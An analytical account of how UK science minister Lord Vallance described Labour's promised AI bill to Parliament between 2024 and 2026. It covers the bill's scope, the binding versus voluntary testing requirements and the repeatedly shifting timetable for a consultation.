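# Lord Vallance's answers to the House of Lords on the UK's promised AI bill

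## The promise and the minister who answered for it

In 2024, Britain's Labour Party promised an AI bill, a law for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Labour won the general election of 4 July 2024, and for more than a year afterwards its ministers described the bill to Parliament without publishing a draft. Patrick Vallance, science minister from July 2024 to July 2026, did much of this in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber. Members of the Lords, known as peers, kept asking him what the bill would cover, when the government would consult on it and when it would arrive. Without a draft, people had to judge the government's intentions from answers like his, and a change of a word or two could be the only public sign that the policy had changed.

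### From the manifesto to the King's Speech

In *Kickstart economic growth*, the manifesto chapter on the economy, the Labour Party promised to make AI safe by "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. The same sentence promised a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour gave no date and did not mention a bill, though rules that bind a company generally need an Act of Parliament. A manifesto covers a whole Parliament, which can last five years, so strictly speaking Labour has until 2029 to keep the promise.

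According to the law firm Bird & Bird in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, Peter Kyle said in February 2024 that a Labour government would bring in a statutory code requiring AI companies to share testing information. Kyle became technology secretary after the election.

A King's Speech opens a session of Parliament and lists the laws the government intends to bring forward in that session. The King reads it out, but ministers write it. In *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), delivered on 17 July, UK ministers undertook to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" imposing requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models.

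So within two weeks of the election "introducing" had become "seek to establish", and the words "binding" and "handful of companies" had gone. The new verb looks even weaker beside the sentence before it, in which the government says it "will legislate" for a new deal for working people. The official text names that law, the Employment Rights Bill, in square brackets, but names no bill after the AI sentence. The missing name alone would not prove much, since a promise to restrict junk food advertising to children has no bill named beside it either, though there too ministers "will" legislate.

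The briefing notes are better evidence. On the same day, the Prime Minister's Office published *The King's Speech 2024* (2024), a booklet of about a hundred pages that describes the programme bill by bill. The King had given AI a sentence in the speech, but the booklet's contents list has no AI bill. It does list two bills the King had not mentioned, the Digital Information and Smart Data Bill and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In his introduction, Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, wrote only that the government would "look to strengthen safety frameworks".

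Reuters reported in *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024) that the government had stopped short of proposing any specific laws. Euronews (2024) added that many people had expected an AI bill that day, similar to the European Union's broad AI Act. The law firm Bird & Bird found nothing in the speech or the notes about what the legislation would contain.

None of this ruled out an AI bill later in the session. The Institute for Government, a think tank, pointed out in *What was in the 2024 King's Speech?* that a government can introduce bills that the speech left out. It also counted 40 bills in the programme, the most since 2005, so the government would have had to find room for an AI bill in a crowded timetable.

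### What Baroness Jones told the Lords

The Lords got their first account of the plan on 30 July 2024, when the Labour peer Lord Knight of Weymouth asked what the government meant to do about regulating AI. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch replied as a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was responsible for AI policy until the government abolished it in July 2026. The website Parallel Parliament (2024) reproduces the exchange from Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

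She said legislation would put "targeted requirements on a handful of companies" developing the most powerful systems and place the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. The government would "consult publicly on the details of the proposals before bringing forward legislation". The institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is the government body that tests advanced AI models. A statutory footing means an Act of Parliament fixes a body's existence and powers, so ministers cannot close it or change its job on their own.

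She introduced all this with the words "as set out in the King's Speech", but ministers had written in the speech only that they would seek to establish legislation, while she said "we will establish" it. Her "handful of companies" came from the manifesto. The statutory footing for the institute was in neither the manifesto pledge nor the speech. A day later, in a written answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces under the title *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she also restored the word "binding", promising "binding regulations". By the end of July, the government had committed itself in the Lords to somewhat more than the King had read out a fortnight before.

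Her answers to follow-up questions were less precise and, taken alone, could have suggested a wide-ranging law. Asked about musicians and writers whose work AI companies were using without payment, she said the government would consider the balance between creators and AI when it consulted on the new legislation. She said live facial recognition would "come forward" as an issue while ministers prepared that legislation, and she suggested that the use of AI in official decisions would too. But when the Conservative Viscount Camrose raised the EU's AI Act, she returned to describing "highly targeted legislation" on the safety risks of the most powerful models.

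Lord Hannett of Everton, another Labour peer, asked about the timeline. She replied by talking about workers who had lost their jobs because of automated decisions, and gave no date.

Her answer of 30 July is the baseline for Vallance's later answers. In it she set out the bill's scope, made a promise about the institute and gave an order of events, but she did not say when any of it would happen.

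### Lord Vallance

Vallance was a professor of medicine at University College London and then head of research and development at the drug company GSK, according to his official UK government biography, *Lord Vallance*. From April 2018 to April 2023 he was government chief scientific adviser, the post that made him well known during the Covid-19 pandemic. Starmer appointed him science minister on 5 July 2024, the day after the election. He was not a member of either House, so the appointment came with a peerage, as Times Higher Education reported in *Sir Patrick Vallance joins Labour government as science minister* (2024).

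Near the end of his time as adviser, Vallance wrote a report for the Conservative government on how to regulate new digital technologies. *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (Vallance, 2023) came out on 15 March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. It proposed handling an emerging technology in stages. Early on, regulators should be flexible and the UK should feel free to diverge from other countries. As the technology grows, regulators should learn from experiments. The UK should seek to harmonise its rules with other countries' only once the technology is becoming established.

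His main recommendation on AI was for several regulators to run a joint "sandbox" within six months. In this live trial, companies would test products on real customers under supervision, with some rules relaxed and no risk of fines. He thought the UK had 12 to 24 months to become one of the best places to build AI companies. On generative AI, he addressed copyright and recommended labels for altered images. He did not propose special duties for the developers of the largest models.

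On timing, Vallance reported a clear view from industry that there was "a greater risk from regulating too early" than too late. He based a milder recommendation on this, that government and regulators should keep talking to industry about safety and build up their own expertise so that they could shape the rules "at the right time". The government's response (HM Government, 2023) accepted every recommendation and printed the industry's warning as part of the ninth, which made avoiding early regulation read as Vallance's own advice.

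The review shows that Vallance was familiar with the question of when to regulate long before peers pressed him on it. It does not show that he was defending a bill he did not want, because a person can favour a light touch for most emerging technologies at first and also think it is time for rules on a few very capable models.

Vallance was a minister of state, the middle rank, and served under Kyle, as Research Professional News noted in *Former government chief scientific adviser to serve in Starmer ministerial team*. In the Lords he spoke for the government as a whole, not for himself. The secretary of state and the cabinet decided whether and when to legislate. His answers are therefore evidence of what the government was willing to say on a given day. If a position he stated later failed to hold, the government was responsible, but not necessarily Vallance himself.

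### How peers put questions

Peers address their questions to "His Majesty's Government", and the government chooses who replies, under the rules in the Lords' procedural handbook on the UK Parliament website. It chose Baroness Jones to answer in July and Vallance in October.

The *Guide to Parliamentary Work* (2024), from the Office of the Leader of the House of Commons, explains Lords oral questions to civil servants. From Monday to Thursday the Lords begin business with up to 40 minutes of oral questions, usually four questions of up to ten minutes each. The House publishes most of them about four weeks ahead, so the department has time to prepare the minister's opening reply, which should not exceed 75 words. Baroness Jones's opening reply on 30 July was exactly 75 words long. The peer who tabled the question then asks a follow-up, and other peers may ask theirs if they get the chance.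 The minister does not receive the text of these follow-up questions in advance.

Vallance's session of 17 October 2024, which Parallel Parliament also transcribes under the title *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), shows the difference between prepared replies and follow-up answers. He opened with a prepared statement whose first words match those of Baroness Jones in July. Nine peers then asked him about loan applications, faked photographs, EU rules, police cameras and Apple's new iPhone, among other things. At one point he apologised that he had "completely forgotten the second point" of a question about copyright, then returned to it. Wording from the opening replies deserves more weight as a statement of policy. An odd phrase in a follow-up answer may be a slip, or it may be closer to what the minister believed was happening in his department, and the transcript alone rarely shows which.

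To get a written answer, a peer submits a question, which parliamentary staff send to a department. The department publishes a reply in a minister's name, ideally within five working days and formally within ten. The minister is responsible for the reply, but officials usually draft it. Their instructions are to answer the question "rather than rehearsing existing policy lines", which suggests that some replies do rehearse them.

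One of Vallance's written answers appears to have been drafted by someone else. In February 2025 a peer asked what had become of the 2023 review. The reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review* (2025), credits the review to "the Government Chief Scientific Adviser" without mentioning that this was Vallance himself. It also counts 11 recommendations, where the government's response had numbered nine. A phrase repeated across several written answers therefore shows the department keeping to its position, and any change in the phrase is probably deliberate.

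Searches of the parliamentary record from October 2024 to September 2025 found seven oral question sessions in which Vallance dealt with the AI bill, several written answers and one debate reply. The debate, on 21 November 2024, was about a Lords committee's report on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) contains his speech. A minister closing such a debate can use far more than 75 words and has to respond to what peers have just said.

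Vallance answered these questions for DSIT, but readers may find the wrong job title on the answers. Parallel Parliament, for example, describes him above the February 2025 answer as a minister in the energy department. He joined that department only on 6 September 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Lord Vallance of Balham*, and kept his DSIT post alongside it.

### What counts as keeping a promise

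Only some of what a minister says about timing can turn out to be false. If he says that the government will publish a consultation by the spring, anyone can check afterwards whether it kept its word. If he says only that he hopes to publish by then, the government breaks no promise by missing the date. "In due course", the standard ministerial phrase for an action with no date attached, sets no deadline, so peers can never show that the government has missed one.

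A parliamentary session usually lasts about a year, and a government bill that has not become law by the end falls unless Parliament has agreed to carry it over. A minister who promises a bill "this session" has therefore set a deadline, even without naming a month. That deadline is slightly flexible, because the government's business managers choose the closing date shortly beforehand. A public consultation also uses some of the session, since ministers have to wait for responses and read them before settling the bill's text.

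A consultation here means a published government document that sets out proposals and invites responses by a deadline, usually before officials have drafted a full bill. Baroness Jones's phrase "consult publicly" fits that meaning. Private meetings with AI companies and academics do not fulfil a promise to consult the public, though they may be useful.

Her July answer sounded firm but committed the government to little. She said that consultation would come before legislation. Introducing a bill without first consulting on it would have broken that promise, but doing neither would not. Her account of the bill's scope is similarly weak, because there is no bill to check "a handful of companies" against. Later answers on scope can still depart from hers, and in Vallance's first, on 17 October, the companies were no longer "a handful".

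## What he said the bill would cover

On 15 October 2024, in response to peers' questions about an international treaty on AI, Vallance said the government would apply an AI Act "only to the limited number of companies at the very forefront of AI" (Hansard, 2024). He said it would deal with "models of tomorrow" that carried particular risk. On 17 October, in the session transcribed by Parallel Parliament, he called the government's approach "only about those general models". A general model, such as those behind ChatGPT, has many different uses, unlike software that only reads chest X-rays.

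Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative, feared that rules for the most powerful models would shut smaller rivals out of the market. Vallance answered that businesses wanted some guard-rails, and cited Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had said so at the government's investment summit that week.

### From general models to superintelligence

Vallance gave his fullest account on 21 November 2024, when he closed the Lords debate on large language models. In the speech, also on Parallel Parliament, he promised "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most advanced AI models". The bill would build on voluntary promises companies had made at the Bletchley Park and Seoul AI summits, and would put the AI Safety Institute on a statutory footing. It would focus on "those systems that are coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today".

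He probably used the last phrase to allow for the time a bill takes, not to exempt every model then on sale. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) expected that by the time the UK passed a bill, models would have advanced at least as far again as they had from GPT-4 to o3, two OpenAI models released about two years apart. On that forecast, a law written around the models of November 2024 would have been out of date by the time it passed.

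The written answers that winter, as published on Parallel Parliament, kept to the same narrow scope. In HL2997, on 10 December, a peer asked what diverging from EU law would cost the economy. Vallance gave no estimate but described the proposals as "highly targeted". In HL3461, of 30 December, he wrote that the government had committed itself in the King's Speech to "new, binding and highly targeted requirements on the handful of companies" at the forefront of AI. The words "binding" and "handful" came from the manifesto, not the King's Speech. A reply on 28 January 2025 correctly called the binding requirements a manifesto commitment.

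That January reply is also the last of these answers to contain the word "binding". On 10 February 2025, Vallance's prepared statement referred to proposals that would "allow us to safely realise the benefits of the most powerful AI systems" (Hansard, 2025). This gives the law's purpose but not what it would require anyone to do. Later in the session, Lord Patel, a crossbencher (a peer with no party), asked which areas existing regulation did not already cover. Vallance said that existing regulators and a separate data bill dealt with the rest, "leaving frontier model control as the unregulated area", and that he wanted "some form of legislation" there. This is as clear as anything he said about where the bill would apply, but much weaker than his November answer on what it would require.

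Vallance's answer to HL5485, of 18 March, also left open who would enforce the rules. Asked about plans for an AI regulator, he said the government would discuss with interested parties how to "establish appropriate oversight where regulatory requirements apply", according to the text on Parallel Parliament. Four months earlier, he had promised to strengthen the AI Safety Institute by law.

In the spring he began to mention technologies that did not yet exist when he described the bill. On 29 April he said it would "look at artificial general intelligence and the emergence of new, cutting-edge AI" (Hansard, 2025). Artificial general intelligence usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. He also mentioned superintelligence that day, which means a system far better at such work than any person. On 5 June he named both again, along with "the latest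 models" (Hansard, *AI Opportunities Action Plan*).

Lord Vallance had already mentioned AGI in November, as something the country was moving towards, and in both spring sessions he listed it alongside new models, so this does not clearly mark a retreat to a law for the distant future. The bigger change is that he had stopped mentioning the companies. Until January he had said whom the bill would bind, but now he described the sort of technology it would look at, which a minister can do without committing himself to regulating anyone.

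Neither description is precise enough to help a lawyer much, because people disagree about what would count as AGI and "most powerful" needs a cut-off. One common solution is to base the cut-off on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ritchie and colleagues explain that the EU's negotiators first set theirs at 10²⁵ operations, which only a handful of models exceeded at the time. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Britain could start at 10²⁶, or keep the cut-off within a factor of ten of the largest model at any point. A moving cut-off would keep the number of models covered small, whereas more models would pass a fixed one as computing gets cheaper. Vallance did not propose either in these answers.

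Vallance was firmer about what the bill would leave out. On 15 October, peers asked about the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which Britain had signed. Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, wanted the AI bill to implement it. Vallance said the government would bring the convention before Parliament in the usual way, and that the bill was "a different proposition". He also treated copyright separately from the bill. In July, Baroness Jones had linked copyright to the bill's consultation, but in November Vallance announced a consultation on copyright alone, and in February he said ministers would decide on any legislation after considering the evidence.

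### Regulators, assurance and the bill

On 29 April Vallance divided the government's approach to AI into three parts. He was answering Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who had just published a report calling for a single AI law across all sectors.

Vallance said new legislation would cover the newest general models. Existing regulators would regulate AI at the point of use, each in its own field, with more money and a shared forum for comparing notes. A market in "assurance" would also develop, in which specialists check whether a system performs as claimed. On 5 June, in the transcript on the monitoring site Westminster Brief, he gave bias as an example of what they would look for. He told Viscount Camrose in April that the bill would not deal with assurance tools or with anything existing regulators could do.

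The AI bill would not apply to an employer that buys software to read CVs and rank applicants. Data protection law applies because the software processes personal data, and the Information Commissioner's Office has published guidance on doing that fairly. The Data (Use and Access) Bill, which Vallance mentioned in February, added safeguards for people when software makes a decision entirely by itself. The employer could also pay an assurance firm to test whether the software ranks women below equally qualified men, though Vallance did not say that anyone would have to.

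Suppose a leading AI company trains a general model more capable than any before it, and the maker of the hiring software rebuilds its product on that model. The medicines regulator would deal with the model only if it were put into a medical device, and the nuclear regulator only if it were used in a nuclear plant. None of the regulators is responsible for the model itself. Under the bill, the company that trained the model would have had duties regardless of how its customers used it. Existing law and assurance would still cover how the software ranks applicants.

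A good argument for splitting the work this way is that developers, unlike their customers, can change a model's training data or teach it to refuse dangerous requests, as Ritchie and colleagues point out. They compare this to aviation, where the law puts separate duties on the manufacturer, the airline and the pilot.

Holmes criticised the first part of the plan on 21 July, asking about fields that had no competent regulator, "such as hiring and recruitment" (Hansard, 2025). He said people were missing shortlists because of AI, without knowing an employer had used it and with nowhere to seek redress. He had raised the same jobseeker's case in February, when Vallance pointed him to the data bill. In a speech on the Employment Rights Bill, published on his website, he had also complained that ministers had ruled out cross-sector AI legislation from the outset.

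Vallance replied that existing regulators were the experts and that the government was helping them work together. He conceded that there were "some aspects of AI that need to be looked at across AI generally", and said this was why the government was consulting on legislation. He added that departments were working on AI's impact on jobs.

Vallance's reply did not resolve the objection. Better coordination between regulators does not help in a field that has no regulator, and AI's effect on the number of jobs is a different problem from applicants being unfairly rejected. The data bill is only a partial answer because he had described it as covering "solely automated" decisions, which may not include those where a recruiter glances at the ranking before sending the rejections. If his concession meant that the AI bill might help Holmes's jobseeker, he was describing a different bill from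 the one he had described in April.

### "A more widespread AI Bill"

Two of Vallance's other remarks that afternoon strengthened the same suspicion. When Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked why the government was not moving faster, Vallance pointed to two existing Acts, on online safety and data, and to a crime bill then before Parliament. He said that "a more widespread AI Bill" needed more care. When Camrose asked about the EU's AI Act, Vallance said, "We are now looking at an AI Bill that would go across".

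This can be read as an announcement that the bill had grown. "More widespread" is an odd way to describe a law for a handful of companies, and "now" suggests a change of plan. Press reports in June had also described a broader bill.

Alternatively, he may have meant the same general models as before, which cut across sectors because people use them everywhere. He had talked like this from the start. On 17 October 2024 he said the most advanced models "cross many different areas", and on 29 April he said they "will cut right the way across other areas". The word "across" had already misled the Labour peer Viscount Stansgate, who in April took him to be promising "cross-sectoral legislation", minutes before Vallance told Camrose that the bill would leave existing regulators' work alone. In July, just before the "go across" remark, he also said that the government was proposing regulation "largely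 through the existing regulators". "More widespread" may only have meant wider than the three laws he had just listed, each of which deals with AI in one area.

The second reading fits the two phrases better, but his prepared opening that day is stronger evidence of a change. In it he gave the legislation two purposes, preparing for AI security risks and "making sure that our statute book is ready for the age of AI". Almost any law on AI would fit the second purpose. He did not limit the bill to the most powerful models or the companies that make them at any point in the session. His words that day do not show that the government had decided on a wider bill, but they leave open that possibility, which his answers in October and April had ruled out.

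A written answer from the previous week adds to the doubt. In HL8978 a peer asked whether existing rules were sufficient to govern advanced AI systems and, if not, what new institutions the government was considering. Vallance replied on 14 July, in the text on Parallel Parliament, that "most AI systems" should be regulated at the point of use. He did not mention legislation or address the advanced systems the peer had asked about. He had been treating those systems as an exception to that rule since October, and the reply to a similar question in March had covered both the rule and the exception. The omission looks deliberate, given how such answers are drafted, but it does not mean the government had dropped the bill. A week later he told the House that the government was preparing a consultation on one.

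### Binding rules and voluntary tests

In the November debate, published in full on Parallel Parliament, Lord Kamall, a Conservative, asked what the government thought of mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. Baroness Stowell, whose committee had recommended the tests, wanted an assurance that they would apply only to the largest and riskiest models. Vallance, who had promised binding requirements for big companies a few minutes earlier, answered that the existing model of testing, "which has been a voluntary one", was "the correct one". He said it had made those companies want to come to the AI Safety Institute.

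Both statements can be true. A law could, for example, require developers to protect their models from theft or report known risks, and still leave them free to decide whether the institute tests anything. Ritchie and colleagues propose similar duties on security and transparency, along with a general duty not to impose intolerable risks on society.

Peter Kyle, Vallance's boss and the minister in charge of the bill, described it differently, saying that it would turn voluntary testing into a legal duty. On 6 November, two weeks before the debate, he told a Financial Times conference that the voluntary testing agreements were working but needed legal force for the leading developers, which the bill would provide, Tech Monitor reported. He had also assured tech firms that it would not become a "Christmas tree bill", one to which everybody adds a favourite cause, according to Computing. Two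 weeks after the debate, he told lawmakers that the conditions on testing would get no stricter when they became law, Hersey (2024) reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*.

Vallance may have been praising how the institute had worked so far, without meaning to rule out a change. His use of "has been" and his remark that the bill would build on voluntary commitments both fit this reading. But the question was about mandatory tests, and a peer who heard only his reply would have concluded that the government opposed them.

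In July 2025 Viscount Colville of Culross, a crossbencher, said that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 model that March without the safety document it had promised to publish. He asked whether this strengthened the case for putting safety testing on a statutory basis. Vallance agreed that safety was very important and described the institute's work with companies, but he did not say yes or no. By then he had stopped mentioning even the promise to put the institute itself on a statutory footing in his answers on the subject.

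### The American and European comparisons

Peers often asked whether the bill would look more like American or European law. On 17 October 2024 Vallance said the US was developing regulation "along similar lines to ours, we believe", while the EU had taken a very broad approach. In November he said the British plan was closer to the American one, because it was for new technologies and added no rules for individual sectors.

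The comparison with the US was fair up to a point when he made it. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) describes an executive order, signed by President Biden in October 2023, that made developers share the results of their safety tests with the government. Its reporting duties applied to systems more advanced than any then in existence, so both countries were targeting the most advanced AI. But the next president can cancel an executive order, and Donald Trump had won the election by the time of the November debate. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a Labour peer, warned in that debate that "soon we are going to be quite heavily underregulated". He was thinking of Trump's choice of a deregulator to run the Federal Communications Commission.

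Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He called the duty to submit safety tests overly burdensome, CIO Dive reported. Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he told officials to identify actions taken under Biden's order and suspend or undo any that hindered American dominance in AI. From then on, a British law with binding requirements would have departed from US federal policy.

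Vallance stopped using the word "binding" in his answers within weeks. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that fear of losing investment, particularly from the US, may have been one reason Labour held back on regulation. The timing is consistent with this, but these answers contain no other evidence for it, and Vallance still promised binding requirements in his reply of 28 January, eight days after Trump's decision.

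Vallance's contrast with the EU was accurate but incomplete. The EU's Act regulates many uses of AI, which he did not want to do, but it also has rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", the same few models he had in mind. His bill would have differed from the Act mostly by leaving out its other rules, which the government did not want to copy. Asked in March 2025 about replicating the Act, Feryal Clark, a Commons minister, promised "targeted measures" in a reply on Parallel Parliament.

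American policy changed again in June 2026, after Anthropic had limited the release of a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Its approach is close to the voluntary testing Vallance had called correct in November 2024, but it lacks the binding requirements he had promised in the same speech.

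## When he said the consultation and the bill would come

Peers also wanted to know when the consultation and the bill would come. Vallance gave a rough date for the consultation several times between October 2024 and September 2025, then stopped giving one. He gave no date for the bill itself in any of the answers found.

Most of his main statements, listed below, come from the Lords. One comes from a hearing before MPs, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Science Minister* (2025), and the last comes from a session about a national AI service, Hansard's *Open Artificial Intelligence Service* (2025).

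| Date | On the consultation | On the bill | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | "in due course"; also "over the next few months" | "we will establish legislation", no date | Parallel Parliament |
| 10 February 2025 | "engaging extensively in due course" | "some form of legislation in due course" | Hansard |
| 11 February 2025 | "in due course" | "committed to bringing it forward", no date | Science, Innovation and Technology Committee |
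| 29 April 2025 | "We will launch a consultation later this year" | "committed to bringing forward AI legislation", no date | Hansard |
| 5 June 2025 | "hope to launch" one "before the end of the year" | "committed to bringing forward AI legislation", no date | Westminster Brief |
| 2 July 2025 (HL8623) | "will launch a public consultation later this year" | "developing legislative proposals", no date | Parallel Parliament |
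| 2 July 2025 (HL8624) | "will launch a public consultation later this year" | "looking at the case for legislation", no date | Parallel Parliament |
| 21 July 2025 | "preparing a consultation", no date | No date | Hansard |
| 3 September 2025 | "it will not be September, but I cannot confirm beyond that" | No date | Hansard |

In October 2024 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked whether public confidence required an Act "sooner rather than later", and Vallance replied by explaining which models the Act would cover. Lord Holmes asked in February 2025 what legislation the government planned for that year, in April whether it planned a cross-sector law that year, and in July when it expected to introduce a bill.

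### From "the next few months" to "in due course"

On 17 October 2024, Vallance gave two different timings within minutes. In his prepared opening, he said the government would consult "in due course". Viscount Colville then asked how British firms operating in the EU would keep in line with EU rules. Vallance replied that "we are starting an extensive consultation process over the next few months", according to Parallel Parliament's transcript.

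The second answer was unscripted. He had just mentioned "consultation and interactions" with the US and the EU, so he may have meant talks with other governments rather than a published document. But the government seems to have expected to publish a consultation soon. In its January 2025 reply to a report by MPs on the governance of AI, it promised to publish one on binding rules shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

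Kyle had made the plan sound almost finished. On 3 December 2024, he told MPs that he was not changing the companies' voluntary code, "merely putting it on to a statutory footing" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2024). He would also turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers do not run day to day. He said the time had come to do this but gave no date, and nobody asked him for one.

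Ten weeks later Vallance described much less advanced plans. On 10 February he told the Lords that the government was still refining its proposals. The next day he appeared before the same committee of MPs, where Jon Pearce asked for an update on the bill. Vallance said the government was committed to bringing it forward and would consult in due course, but he could not give "any more timelines". Pearce then asked whether President Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order had affected the drafting. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, Vallance replied, "There is no Bill at the moment", only "a series of discussions around what it might look like".

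The reply was accurate, since no draft had appeared, but it did not answer Pearce's question, because events in Washington can change a government's plans before it has drafted any legislation.

Press reports later that month gave the answer Vallance had not given. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* reported that people had expected the bill before Christmas, but that it would now come in summer 2025 at the earliest because ministers were wary of discouraging AI investment, especially by American firms. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* also attributed the delay to a wish to align with the new US administration.

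These reports don't independently confirm the story, which TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease* traced to anonymous Labour sources who had spoken to the Guardian. The sources' account fits the public record, in which "shortly" became "in due course" around the time Trump took office. In these answers, Vallance never gave American pressure as a reason for the delay.

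### A date for the consultation

On 29 April Vallance said in his prepared opening, "We will launch a consultation later this year". This was the first of his statements with a checkable deadline, 31 December 2025.

The new date was progress for the consultation but closer to bad news for the bill. The government had promised to consult before legislating, so the date also showed roughly how early a bill could come. Its copyright consultation, which closed on 25 February 2025, had run for ten weeks. An AI consultation of the same length launched at the very end of December would have closed in mid-March 2026, and ministers would still have had to read the responses and settle the bill's text. Even an autumn launch would have left little chance of a bill in 2025. Holmes had asked about legislation in that year, and Vallance's answer was in effect no, although he did not say so.

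On 5 June he said the government hoped to launch the consultation before the end of the year, which did not commit it to doing so. "Hope" was probably loose wording and not a change of policy, because it came at the end of a long follow-up answer and he went back to "will launch" in two written answers on 2 July.

Kyle said more about the bill that month. He expected to introduce it in the next session, as a broader law covering copyright as well as safety, according to a Guardian report relayed in Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. The Guardian's sources thought the next King's Speech might come in May 2026, which would put the bill at least a year away.

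Nothing in this contradicts Vallance, because the government could sensibly have consulted in late 2025 and introduced a bill after May 2026. But a peer who relied on his answers would have known only about the consultation. In his later answers, he did not tell the Lords the more important news, that the government no longer meant even to introduce the bill in the session whose King's Speech had promised to seek it.

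Chris Bryant, another minister in the department, was vaguer than either of them. On 25 June the Conservative MP Sir John Whittingdale asked when the government would bring forward legislative proposals on AI. Bryant replied, according to the text on Westminster Brief, "As soon as we have legislative proposals on AI, we will introduce them". Taken literally, his answer meant that no such proposals existed yet, though Vallance had been telling the Lords since February that the government was refining them.

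### The two written answers of 2 July

A week after Bryant's reply, Vallance answered two written questions about the bill on the same day. In HL8623, a peer asked whether the government would give oversight of AI to an existing regulator or set up a new one. Vallance replied that the government was "developing legislative proposals to support the safe development of the most powerful AI systems", according to the text on Parallel Parliament.

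In HL8624, a peer quoted Lord Vallance's April answer and asked on what date the consultation would start. He replied that the government was "looking at the case for legislation which delivers on our manifesto commitment", as Parallel Parliament records. Like the April answer, his reply ended by promising a public consultation later that year, but it gave no start date.

If the government is developing proposals, it has presumably decided to legislate, whereas it may still decide against legislation if it is looking at the case for it. The distinction is not entirely clear, because in HL8624 Vallance also wrote that "we are continuing to refine our proposals". The wording may differ only because two officials started from different stock paragraphs.

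If so, the paragraph in HL8624 was probably the newer one. The main phrase in HL8623 goes back to his prepared opening of 10 February, when he also said that the government was "developing legislative proposals" for the most powerful systems. HL8624 contains the line about making the statute book ready for the age of AI, which he repeated almost word for word in his prepared opening of 21 July. The department seems to have been moving towards the vaguer text.

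On 21 July, Lord Vallance said that the government was preparing a consultation "in order to gather views on the proposals". This was firmer than his earlier phrase "looking at the case for legislation", but less firm than his statement in both April and June that the government "remain committed to bringing forward AI legislation". He repeated neither on 21 July. This is not enough to conclude that ministers had reopened the decision to legislate, but his wording from July would have allowed them to.

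### Why he said the government should wait

On 21 July, Vallance no longer gave an end-of-year date. He said in his opening that the government would "update Parliament in due course", so the stock phrase "in due course" now applied to news about the consultation rather than to the consultation itself. Holmes said he had hoped to have the consultation for his summer reading, and Vallance offered to recommend some good books.

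Until then, the reason he gave most often was that the government was still refining its proposals. In April he added that the government wanted the proposals to be proportionate and to encourage investment. He never said which points were unsettled, so peers could hardly judge whether the work was taking too long.

He also argued that the technology was changing quickly. On 10 February he said the government wanted an approach that was "future-proofed". The next day he told MPs that some people expected artificial general intelligence within a year or two and others not for a decade or more. "If you over-regulate in fast-moving technologies, you kill them", he said, but regulators who acted too late would have a problem too. His 2023 review took a similar position.

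It is a fair reason to avoid writing technical details into an Act, but a weaker reason to delay the Act, because Vallance said in July that even the best regulation would "none the less need to change". If the government will have to revise the rules whenever it introduces them, it gains less by waiting for the technology to settle, and might do better to pass a short law that ministers can update.

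His argument about international regulation was stronger. In February he told MPs that it was "pretty pointless ending up with completely bespoke regulation in one country". He said that countries usually diverge at first and then quite quickly need to harmonise so that companies can develop international products. In October 2024, Viscount Camrose had pointed out that AI developers could move their work away from any country whose rules they disliked, and Vallance had agreed that the rules of different regions would have to work together.

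But Vallance did not say how much agreement would be enough. By July 2025 Trump had withdrawn the American rules that Vallance once compared with his own, and Vallance thought the EU also wanted to change parts of its Act. Waiting for both sets of rules to settle might take years. Britain had also declined to sign a declaration that 60 countries signed at the Paris AI summit in February. When the Liberal Democrat Baroness Kramer asked on 29 April which words the government had objected to, Vallance said he would write to her with the details, according to Hansard.

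On 21 July his main argument was against haste. He told Lord Clement-Jones it would be "very wrong to try to rush this", and later told Camrose that "if we rush the consultation, we will get this wrong". A government can waste a consultation by asking the public about half-formed ideas. But consulting is one of the main ways to avoid rushing a law, and a year had passed since the King's Speech. His argument supports a long gap between the consultation and the bill much better than it supports delaying the consultation.

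### What peers could not get him to answer

On 10 February Camrose complained that Labour had promised a bill in opposition and in government but continued to say very little about what it would do. He said this was creating "real challenges for AI labs and their customers", and for copyright holders and civil society groups. He asked for some reassurance "that there is actually a plan".

According to Hansard, Vallance called the matter urgent and said the government remained committed to legislation. He was in a poor position to dispute the complaint, because he had said minutes earlier that getting regulation right was good for investment, and had argued in October that companies needed some certainty. A promised law with no published content gives them very little certainty, since they can't prepare for its rules or safely assume there will be none.

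Camrose tried again on 29 April, asking for the "scope, timing and purpose" of the legislation. Vallance said, "I can certainly give the noble Viscount an indication of the scope", and did so, but his reply did not cover timing or purpose. His opening remarks that day had covered the timing of the consultation and, in general terms, the purpose of the law, but Camrose still had no date for the bill.

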